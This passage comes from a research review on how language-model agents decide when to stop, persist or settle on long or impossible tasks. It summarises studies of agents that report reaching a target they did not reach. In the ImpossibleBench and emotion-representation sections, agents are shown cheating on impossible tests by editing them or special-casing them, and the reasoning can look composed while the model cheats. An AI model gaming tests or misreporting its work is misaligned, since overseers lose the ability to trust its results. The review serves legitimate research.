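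| Compensatory control | Workload, with a cheaper method available | The agent cuts checks or side tasks first and protects the main result | It stops without changing its method, or the main result gets worse first |
| Aspiration level | How good the early results are, with the payoffs unchanged | The agent stops at the first result above some level, which falls after a run of poor results | It stops after a set number of attempts, whatever it has found |
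| Self-efficacy | Feedback about its success on similar tasks | The agent states a higher chance of success and works longer before quitting | Its stated chance rises but it works no longer |
| Goal gradient | The share of the task marked as done, with the same work left | The agent quits less often when a larger share is marked as done | It quits equally often at every share |
| Sunk cost | Only the recorded amount of past work, with the remaining task fixed | The agent continues more often when the record shows more work | It continues equally often, or less often |
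| Grit | The kind of task, for the same set of agents | The agents that persist longest on one kind of task also do so on others | The order of the agents changes from one kind of task to another |

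## Language models in experiments designed for human quitting

Researchers have given language models several of the experiments that psychologists designed to study when people quit. But a model's training data may include the original studies and how people usually respond. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a list of options instead of writing text. Jev answered a famous probability question correctly all 500 times and a reworded version of it wrongly all 500 times. Likewise, a model that does well on a famous sunk-cost story may have learned about that story rather than the principle behind it.

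### Sunk-cost stories

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) ran Staw's investment role-play 2,000 times with o4-mini, an OpenAI model. The table shows how much of the second $20 million the model allocated, on average, to the division that had received the first investment.

| Who chose the division | Division did badly | Division did well |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
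| Someone else | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

The students in Staw's experiment gave about $13 million to a failing division they had chosen themselves. The model cut such a division's funding, and cut it slightly more when it had chosen the division itself. But in that condition Barkett and colleagues also warned the model that senior managers were watching and that its job depended on sound judgment. That warning may have made it more careful. The model's answers also look much like people's answers in the replications that found no escalation.

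In another 2,000 trials, the model advised an executive who already had a plan. It never endorsed a plan to reinvest in a failing division. It also endorsed only 13% of plans to move money out of such a division, so it seems to have been unlikely to endorse a plan that followed bad results.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found even less sign of a sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. Bose tested twelve conditions, using a textbook story or an invented one, telling the model which experiment it was in or not, and giving it an agreeable personality, a disagreeable one or none. Mentioning past spending made no difference to how often the model continued in nine conditions and changed it by at most 1.9 percentage points in the other three, compared with about 35 points in people. Naming the experiment did change the model's behaviour in a conformity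 test, where it went along with a group's obviously wrong answer 83% of the time, compared with never when the experiment wasn't named. So the model sometimes reproduces the result an experiment is known for, but it didn't do so for sunk costs.

Bose's stories state outright that continuing has poor prospects and that abandoning the project would be more cost-effective, which nearly tells the model what to choose. If a model abandons the project almost every time, any effect of past spending will not be visible in the results.

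Jev's yes-or-no answers hid an effect of past spending that appeared in its probabilities. Imperatrice and colleagues gave it a story from Arkes and Blumer and a reworded version, and in all 2,000 responses it refused to invest. But adding past spending to the original story raised its stated probability of investing from 1% to 6% or 7%, depending on the order of the options. In the reworded version, the probability rose from zero to about 9%. These increases aren't necessarily errors if the past spending also brought the project closer to completion, as it did in the story about the unfinished plane.

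Results from other models are mixed. According to *CogBias* (2026), Malberg and colleagues found that models recommended continuing failing projects when the story mentioned sunk costs, even when the expected value favoured stopping. Bose cites Pagliaro's tests of eight models, in which the sunk-cost effect was weak or negligible. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the effect's size and direction varied between models.

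Some of this variation may come from whether the stories state the project's chance of success. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested models from 2023 and 2024 on questions about preferences, such as attitudes to risk, and beliefs, such as forecasts. Newer and larger models gave more human-like answers about preferences but more rational answers about beliefs. A sunk-cost story usually involves both, because the project's chance of success is a belief and the wish not to waste money is a preference. Bose's stories stated the prospects, so they tested only the preference, and gpt-oss-120B showed no sign of that preference.

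### Pairs of models and a character under pressure

Barkett and colleagues also had pairs of models discuss the second investment after the first had gone badly. The share of pairs that escalated was 46.2% when one model made the decision and the other only advised, and 99.2% when the two were equals.

These figures are hard to interpret because the published results are inconsistent. The average share going to consumer products is listed as 0.462 for the unequal pairs and 0.992 for the equal pairs, exactly the same as the escalation rates. With almost the same number of pairs in each group, the overall average should be about 0.73, but the same table gives 0.487. The experiment also didn't test a single model under the same instructions and scoring, so it can't show how much the discussion added. The equal pairs may have tended to agree on whichever proposal came first.

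In a last set of 2,000 trials, the model played a finance executive who had championed a declining division for more than twenty years. His stock options depended on the division, his job and reputation were at risk, and he was going through a divorce and had a child's college fees to pay. The model gave the division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget, and at least 60% in 97% of trials.

Barkett and colleagues didn't test this story without the pressures, so it is unclear which of them mattered, if any. The character also had a financial reason to favour the division, regardless of how much had already been spent on it. A novelist might well give the same answer if asked what this man would do, so the result may only show that the model can play a part.

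### When the past work is in the log

In all of these tests, the model reads a short story about the past and makes one decision, sometimes after a few messages. An agent on a long task can stop after any step, so a bias too small to show up in a single answer could still matter. An agent with a 3% chance of quitting at each step would last about 33 steps on average. If its past work lowered that chance to 1%, it would last about 100. Bose collected about 160 answers in each condition, which is too few to reliably detect a difference of two percentage points.

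A short story also can't show how an agent responds to a log full of its own commands and error messages. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, came closer by putting past work into the log. Their agents searched small collections of documents about fictional people and events. In one task, the agent had to find which organisation the curator of an event had founded. The right route led from the event to the curator and then to the founding record, while a wrong route led through the organising committee to a different organisation.

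Before the agent started, Xiao and Yu filled its log with ten searches along the dead end, presented as its own. The agent then had 12 tool calls left. They counted it as having changed strategy if at least one search returned mostly documents from the right route. For comparison, they gave the same agents equally long logs of ten irrelevant searches.

Eight of the nine models changed strategy every time after the irrelevant searches. After the dead end, seven of those eight did so less often, with drops of 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points, including 5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 15 for Claude Opus 5. The eighth, MiniMax M2.5, still changed strategy every time. The ninth model, Qwen3-Next, changed strategy 87% of the time after the irrelevant searches and 23.5% of the time after the dead end.

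Both logs contain ten searches, so the total amount of past work can't explain the difference. Work on one particular route could explain it, but the dead-end log also contains names and documents that suggest what to search for next, and the irrelevant log doesn't. An agent may have kept following that route because it still looked promising. Most of Qwen3-Next's drop appeared after only two dead-end searches, which also suggests that the amount of work wasn't what mattered most.

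Xiao and Yu then described identical searches either as the agent's own or as notes from a previous assistant. An agent reluctant to waste its own work should have changed strategy more readily when the searches were attributed to the previous assistant, but no model showed a reliable difference. This fits the explanation that agents follow leads, but it does not rule out a sunk-cost effect, because people also show one for money that others have spent.

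Agents given invented logs may not behave as they would after making their own mistakes. In a smaller test, Xiao and Yu rigged the early search results so that agents took the dead-end approach on their own. Agents that later reached a search that wasn't rigged usually changed strategy, but many runs ended before that point.

### Staying with a goal too long

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) gave five models the goal-commitment task that Holton and colleagues had used with people. The player fills nets with crabs, octopuses or fish over 300 rounds. A net can hold only one kind of animal, so switching to another kind empties it. The number of each kind on offer changes from round to round, so it is sometimes worth losing a half-full net to switch to a more plentiful kind.

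The indifference point measures persistence. It is how much the player would gain by leaving the current net at the moment when they are equally likely to stay or leave. It is zero for a perfect player, positive for one who stays too long and negative for one who leaves too soon. Each model played 40 times.

| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled | Chose the best alternative after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
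| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |

The fifth model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, isn't in the table because it changed animals in only ten of its 40 games, and only once in each of those. GPT-5 also stayed longer than people. Gemini and Qwen3 were close to the human figure, but Qwen3 filled fewer nets, partly because it chose worse alternatives when it left. Centaur, which its developers trained on psychology experiments to predict human choices, left too early. It also often gave answers that weren't among the options, so its switching may have been partly random.

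Gemini's resemblance to people could come from its training, since the human data were public and may have been included. Claude's persistence might have more to do with a warning in the instructions, written in capital letters, that changing animals would lose everything in the net. Rewording the warning would be an easy way to test this.

In another game from the same paper, players chose which potion to brew and tried to guess its recipe. People chose the same potion as on the previous turn 54% of the time and got the recipe right on 40% of turns. GPT-5.4, which played through a web browser, repeated its choice 84% of the time and was right on 27% of turns. It often tried the same ingredients again whether or not they had worked, although the recipes never changed and retrying failed ingredients couldn't succeed. The model may just have been copying what it did before. Nothing suggests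 that its apparent stubbornness came from giving weight to its earlier attempts.

### Settling early in a search

Models can also settle too early on an option that is good but not the best. In *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), models had a fixed number of queries to find the highest point on a hidden curve, the best node in a hidden tree, or the settings that satisfied the most hidden conditions. Each problem contained traps, such as a branch of the tree that gave good results at first and then stopped improving.

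JafariRaviz and colleagues compared the models with simple rules a few lines long. The rule for the curve used 80% of its queries to sample the whole range and the rest to sample near the best point so far. The table gives GPT-5's average score with 48 queries at its lowest reasoning setting, where 1 is the best possible result.

| Task | GPT-5, one run of 48 queries | GPT-5, best of four runs of 12 | Simple rule, 48 queries |
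|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Tree | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Conditions | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

In one failed run on the curve, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, explored for six queries and then spent the other 42 queries around peaks it had already found. If the highest peak can be detected from 5% of the range, six random queries have a 26% chance of finding it, and 38 have an 86% chance.

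The models had to use all their queries, so they gained nothing by staying near a mediocre peak, whereas people who stop searching early may be saving time or attention. More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5 mini scored lower on the curve and the tree with medium reasoning than with minimal reasoning.

The models didn't quit any of these tasks, but they kept working on too narrow a part of the problem. Splitting the queries into separate runs usually helped, although a single run could in principle make the same queries. For example, if a run of 48 queries succeeds 30% of the time and a run of 12 succeeds 20% of the time, four short runs have a 59% chance of at least one success. Short runs force the model to abandon its first idea and start again, so quitting sooner would often have been better on these tasks.

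### Longer traces on failed attempts

The length of a reasoning trace is a more direct measure of how long a model keeps working. De Varda and colleagues reported in 2025 that, in seven reasoning tasks, problems that take people longer also tend to produce longer traces. Wang reanalysed data from three of those tasks to see whether working longer was associated with success or failure.

Differences in puzzle difficulty can distort this comparison. Suppose models use 5,000 tokens on every easy puzzle and 20,000 on every hard one, and solve 90% of the easy puzzles and 10% of the hard ones. With equal numbers of each, their successful traces would average 6,500 tokens and their failed ones 18,500, even though successes and failures on any given puzzle use the same number of tokens. Wang therefore compared attempts at the same puzzle.

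The main task was H-ARC, in which the solver works out a rule from examples and applies it to a coloured grid. People's successful attempts typically took about 27% longer than failed attempts at the same puzzle, whereas the models' failed traces were about 26% longer than their successful ones. When Wang analysed people and models together, the ratio of successful to failed duration was about half as large for models as for people (a difference of −0.66 on a logarithmic scale).

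The true difference may be somewhat closer to zero than the joint estimate of −0.66. The joint analysis assumes that a hard puzzle lengthens human attempts and model traces by the same proportion, but the models' traces grew more with difficulty, and the estimate probably includes some of that extra growth. The separate estimates for people and models give a difference of about −0.47, which is also negative.

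A second task, which asked about everyday physical and social situations, gave a similar but less certain pattern. The third, on logical relations, gave much weaker evidence. When Wang analysed people and models separately, successful attempts were longer for both. Failed model traces were longer only when Wang analysed the two groups together. Each model also made only five to eight errors.

The sample also included only six reasoning models, all with published weights, and each model attempted each puzzle only once. The analysis can therefore compare a model that failed a puzzle with another that solved it, but not one model's successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle. DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't produce a separate reasoning trace, also wrote more when it was wrong on the third task, so the pattern may not be specific to reasoning models.

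Wang's title, *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, fits only some of the human failures. Among failed attempts on H-ARC, the quickest quarter involved a median of 16 changes to the grid and the slowest quarter 79. Some people seem to have given up early, while others worked hard and got it wrong. A wrong answer doesn't show which happened, because a careless guess and an answer the person believed both count as failures.

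De Varda's finding and Wang's are compatible. On H-ARC, the correlations between trace length and human solving time were only 0.16 to 0.30, so people and models could still differ a lot in when they stop. Researchers also disagree about whether trace length measures effort at all. As Wang recounts, Dujmović objected that a correlation doesn't show that people and models work in similar ways. Vankov and colleagues found that raising reasoning effort barely changed accuracy in five of six tasks, and Hu suggested that much of a trace may be for show. De Varda and colleagues replied that the correlation still needs explaining. The answer probably depends on the task, since longer traces did help DeepSeek's newer model on very hard maths problems.

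### Shorter traces on the hardest puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple found behaviour closer to human disengagement when they gave reasoning models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, which they could make harder one disc at a time. The models' reasoning traces grew longer as the puzzles got harder, but then shortened as accuracy fell towards zero, even though the models had tokens left. This resembles the effort ceiling from the heart studies.

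Critics pointed out that some of the puzzles gave models a good reason to stop. The models had to write out every move of the Tower of Hanoi, which takes 2^*n* − 1 moves with *n* discs, or 1,023 moves with ten discs and 32,767 with 15. A model that stops reasoning because the list would be too long may be deciding sensibly. Some of the river-crossing puzzles also had no solution, because under the puzzle's rules six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three.

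The experiment varied difficulty but not the reward for success. A larger reward should move the drop to a harder puzzle if the models have an effort ceiling, but should make no difference if they stop because the answer won't fit.

Wang's data show no sign of a similar drop, although several of the models are newer than Shojaee's study. Traces on H-ARC puzzles that the models usually failed were about three times as long as those on puzzles they usually solved. But Wang fitted a straight line to the relationship between difficulty and trace length, which could miss a drop on the hardest puzzles.

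### Predicting their own success

A model can follow a sensible stopping rule and still persist too long if it overestimates its chances. Barkan, Black and Sourbut tested for this overconfidence in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) and found it in every model they tried. Most models still predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. Their decisions about which tasks to accept were roughly sensible given their estimates.

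If success earns a point and failure loses one, a model that estimates its chance of success at 70% when it is really 40% will accept the task and lose 0.2 points on average. Telling it to ignore sunk costs wouldn't help, because they don't affect its decision.

Pal and colleagues (2025) concluded that models' decisions about whether to use a search tool don't align with their stated confidence. Accepting a bet with stated payoffs may be easier than noticing, in the middle of a task, the need to look something up.

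Barkan and colleagues also found that several models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. This could easily be mistaken for a sunk-cost effect, since a model whose estimate of its chance of success rises as it works will be less likely to quit the longer it has worked. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to ask for the estimate at each step and check whether past work still predicts persistence when the estimate is the same.

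## Agents on long or impossible tasks

Benchmarks for agents involve more realistic work than a fishing game or a story about a failing division. An agent might spend hours speeding up a program, and researchers can see from the log whether it stopped early, kept going or took a shortcut. But benchmarks rarely vary one factor at a time. An agent that stops after an hour may have expected no further progress, or it may have been trained to keep runs short. Most of these results are therefore better evidence of what agents do than of why they do it.

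### Losing count

Codex lets the model decide when to stop, which is common. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) examined the documentation of popular agent frameworks and found that they routinely rely on some signal from the model to determine when to stop.

In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents keep going until they have really finished. In the main test, an agent had to find 10, 25, 50 or 100 items in a software project, such as files that match a description. A hidden checker counted only correct items and ignored repeats. Each item was fairly easy to find, so when agents fell short, it probably wasn't because the work was too hard for them. An agent could fail by openly stopping before it reached the target, falsely claiming to have reached it, or running out of steps.

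Three OpenAI models each ran in two agent programs. The table averages the success rates of the six combinations, with 36 tasks in each.

| What the program did | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Let the agent stop whenever it chose | 20% |
| Refused to let it stop before the target | 25% |
| Also kept track of past searches and removed repeated items | 73% |

Refusing to let agents stop helped much less than it should have if giving up had been their main problem. Many spent the extra steps submitting items they had already found, and nearly 90% of GPT-4.1 mini's submissions were repeats. In one of the two programs, GPT-5.4 repeated itself much less and early stopping mattered more. Blocking early stopping there raised the number of completed tasks from 11 to 17 of 36, and keeping track of progress raised it to 25.

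Two commercial coding agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4, did better. They completed many of the 50-item tasks, but only three of nine 100-item tasks in each condition. With only nine tasks, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 70%. Adding a checklist to the instructions didn't help. None of the human models of quitting explains this failure well, because someone who has lost count may stop while still wanting to finish.

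### Stopping with time left

*AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 36 programming and research tasks with time limits of two to 12 hours. Each task started with a working solution that left a lot of room for improvement. Final scores were more closely related to how persistently an agent measured and revised its work than to the quality of its first attempt.

One task was to speed up a calculation that took 750 milliseconds. Claude Opus 4.6 went through 44 rounds of changes in about 40 minutes and cut the time to 18 milliseconds, compared with 100 milliseconds for a human-written solution. Grok 4.20 measured its speed once and stopped soon afterwards. Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 often submitted their work after little exploration, with much of their time unused.

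Persistence may not have caused the better scores, though. An agent that keeps finding improvements has more reason to continue than one whose last five changes all failed, so skill could produce both long runs and high scores.

Xu and colleagues came closer to testing the cause by running four models in a different agent program and telling them to keep optimising rather than submit the first version that passed. On 25 of the tasks, two of the weaker models gained 0.13 and 0.20 points on a scale from 0 to 1, but GPT-5.4 lost 0.03. These results suggest that more persistence helps some models more than others, but because the program changed along with the instructions, they don't show how much of the gains came from the instructions.

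A model's apparent persistence also depends on how it is measured. On the tasks that involved programming graphics chips, DeepSeek-V4-Pro reasoned at such length before each action that it took fewer than ten actions before time ran out in nine of its 12 attempts. It would rank among the most persistent models by time spent, but among the least by number of actions.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six newer models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and on research tasks they tended to rely on their first attempts. Relying on a first attempt is closer to satisficing than to quitting, since the models did hand in an answer.

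### Working to a deadline

GPT-5.4's early stopping seems atypical of OpenAI's later models. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours, then repeated them with limits as short as 1/128 of the original. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol used nearly all of whatever time they had. Claude Fable 5.2 stopped after 82% to 88% of it, and Claude Opus 5.5 after 60% to 75%.

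The Claude models' behaviour is hard to reconcile with a rule that weighs the value of further work. The shortest time limit for an eight-hour task is less than four minutes. An agent usually has much more to gain by continuing after three minutes than after six hours, so under such a rule it should use nearly all of a short limit and a smaller share of a long one.

Cole and colleagues then changed only the deadline they stated to Opus 5.5. When Opus had eight hours instead of four, it scored 14.3 points higher out of 100 on designing an electric aircraft and 7.1 points higher on a storm-surge forecasting task. Yet most of the eight-hour runs ended within four hours, and no run in either group reached its limit. With the four-hour deadline, Opus often stopped work on the aircraft after about an hour.

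Opportunity cost doesn't easily explain this, because Opus had no other task to spend its unused hours on. It may have treated the deadline as a hint about how much work the task needed. People do this too. Someone with a week to write a report will probably plan a longer one than someone with an afternoon. But GLM-5.3 worked on the aircraft for the same time, and scored the same, whether its stated deadline was eight hours or sixteen.

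Agents may also stop too early because they think their work is better than it is. When Cole and colleagues asked 14 models to forecast their scores on hidden tests from the log of each run, all of them overestimated, by 21 points on average. With an error of that size, an agent that meant to stop at 70 would stop at 49. It would seem to have a low aspiration level or little persistence, although it stopped early because it overestimated its score.

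### What extra hours add

*EdgeBench* (2026), by ByteDance's Seed research team, ran five models for 12 hours on each of 134 tasks, including scientific analysis, programming and mathematical proof. The table shows Claude Opus 4.8's average best score so far, out of 100.

| Hours | Score | Points gained per hour since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.0 | 19.5 |
| 4 | 45.7 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 48.1 | 1.2 |
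| 8 | 49.8 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 51.3 | 0.2 |

Average scores for all five models closely followed the curve

S(*t*) = S_max / [1 + (*t*_mid / *t*)^β],

where S_max is the highest score the agent is heading towards, *t*_mid is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β is how sharply the score rises. A rough fit to the table gives a ceiling of 54 for Opus 4.8, with half of that reached in about 50 minutes. If the curve continued, another 12 hours would add only about 1.5 points. Runs of 28 and 72 hours on some of the tasks followed the same kind of curve.

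Whether the later hours are worthwhile depends on how else the operator could use them. With 12 hours and six typical tasks, an operator would get about 234 points in total by spending two hours on each, compared with 51 from spending all 12 on one. With only one task and cheap computation, it makes sense to let the agent continue. The curve doesn't show which of these situations an agent takes into account.

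An average like this is also a poor guide to when to quit a particular task. In one run, a GPT-5.5 agent tried to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It submitted 224 versions, of which only 27 improved its best score by at least 0.1 percentage points. The largest jump came between the fourth and fifth hours, after the agent had worked out which part of the analysis was limiting its score. An agent that gave up after ten submissions without progress could easily have quit before that jump.

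### One long run or several short ones

An agent that keeps going can learn from its mistakes, but it can also get stuck on an idea. On 17 EdgeBench tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 in one 12-hour run. The best of six separate two-hour runs averaged 36.1, so the agent's record of earlier work helped more than extra tries alone. In OWE-Bench, one full-length run also beat the better of two half-length runs by 5.7 points.

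Short runs did better on the search problems in *Failing to Explore*, and *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) reports that splitting a budget across several shorter sessions can beat one long session. In one of its runs, agents working on code for a graphics chip repeatedly declared their work optimal and waited, even after prompts to continue. Restarting them made little difference because each agent read the same conversation, including its earlier decision to stop.

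Past work can therefore make an agent more likely to quit, which is the opposite of a sunk-cost effect. An agent that reads a long record of attempts ending in "this is optimal" has an apparent reason to stop, even if the claim is false. A record of test results and failed approaches is more useful because it helps the agent choose what to try next. This may be why long runs did well in EdgeBench, where agents received regular feedback on their submissions.

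### When the tests can't be passed

Many coding agents judge their progress by running tests. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed such tests to contradict the written task. If a correct function would return 2, for example, a changed test might require 3. The researchers told agents to follow the written task over the tests and not to edit the tests. An agent could pass only by breaking these instructions, so every pass counted as cheating.

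On tasks from real software projects with directly conflicting tests, GPT-5 cheated on 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 50% and OpenAI's o3 on 49%. When one test instead had the wrong expected value, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the software-project tasks but only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised a test and returned whatever it required.

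The wording of the instructions made a large difference on the short problems with conflicting tests. When told to follow the specification and pass all the tests, GPT-5 and o3 each cheated on more than 85% of tasks. When told to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, GPT-5 cheated on 1% and o3 on 33%. On the larger projects, a similar change reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

So even the 54% came from agents instructed to stop if the tests were wrong. But the program running them made stopping difficult, because after each failed submission it sent back the errors and asked for another attempt, up to a fixed limit. Across all the models, allowing repeated submissions raised honest success on the original projects from 80% to 83% and cheating on the impossible ones from 33% to 38%.

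### Giving agents a way out

Zhong and colleagues then let agents end the task by submitting a short message asking for human help. GPT-5's cheating rate dropped from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

This is close to an experiment that Eisenberger didn't run in his anagram studies, one where people could either cheat or leave. The two OpenAI models seem to have cheated mostly as a substitute for quitting. They took shortcuts when the program kept prompting them for another attempt, and mostly stopped taking them when they could hand the task back. Similarly, compensatory control theory holds that people may lower the standard of their work when they can't abandon it.

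However, the option also included a warning that a task might contain errors. That could have lowered agents' expectancy of passing honestly, or shown them that the developers would accept an unfinished task. A better test would give every agent the same warning and let only half of them leave.

Giving agents the option to stop and ask for help may also lead them to abandon tasks they could have solved. Zhong and colleagues found a relatively small loss of performance on the original problems. Suppose that an agent handles 1,000 tasks, ten of them impossible, and that the option makes it abandon 2% of the possible ones unnecessarily. At GPT-5's cheating rates, the option prevents between four and five cases of cheating and loses about 20 honest solutions. The option is then worthwhile if a hidden cheat does more than about four times as much harm as an unnecessary request for help. If half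 the tasks were impossible, the option would prevent 225 cases of cheating and lose only ten solutions.

Cheating is much rarer on some other benchmarks. Cole and colleagues found attempts in 38 of 2,912 OWE-Bench runs, or 1.3%, though the rate was 5.3% for Gemini 4 Argon. The models were about a year newer, but the tasks also gave less incentive to cheat. Every honest improvement could raise the score, no pass mark was out of reach, and agents couldn't see the final tests. Comparing the two benchmarks therefore doesn't show how much the models have improved.

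### A representation of desperation

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) looked for a cause of Claude Sonnet 4.5's shortcuts in the model's internal activity. Researchers asked the model to write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, then recorded its internal activity as it processed the stories and identified a characteristic pattern for each emotion. The pattern for "desperate" also became active outside the stories, for example when Claude noted during a long coding session that it was using up its tokens.

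The researchers then gave the model programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. In one, it had to add up a list of numbers faster than was possible. The "desperate" pattern was weak during the first attempt, grew stronger after each failure, and peaked when the model considered a shortcut that worked only because of a quirk in the test data. Once the shortcut passed the tests, the pattern faded.

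That sequence alone wouldn't show that the pattern caused the cheating, since the growing list of failures could have caused both. So the researchers changed the pattern directly while the model worked on similar tasks. Strengthening it raised the cheating rate from about 5% to about 70%, while strengthening the pattern for "calm" lowered the rate.

This is good evidence that the representation can cause this model to take shortcuts. It doesn't show that Claude felt desperate or frustrated, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it did. Such representations mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write, including fictional characters' emotions, rather than a lasting mood that builds up over a task. Artificially strengthening a representation may also have a larger effect than the changes during ordinary work.

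An agent's writing may not reveal its internal state either. When the researchers weakened the "calm" pattern, the model cheated more and wrote outbursts in capital letters. When they strengthened the "desperate" pattern, cheating increased by the same amount, but the model's reasoning sometimes looked composed and methodical. A researcher who searched the reasoning for signs of frustration would have missed those cases.

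The experiment does not show whether the "desperate" pattern makes a model try to get out of the task or try harder to pass it. Researchers could test this by strengthening the pattern on the same impossible tasks while giving the model an easy way to quit. If the model then quit more often, the pattern would seem to promote escape by any available means. If it kept cheating instead, giving models the option to quit would be a much less reliable safeguard.
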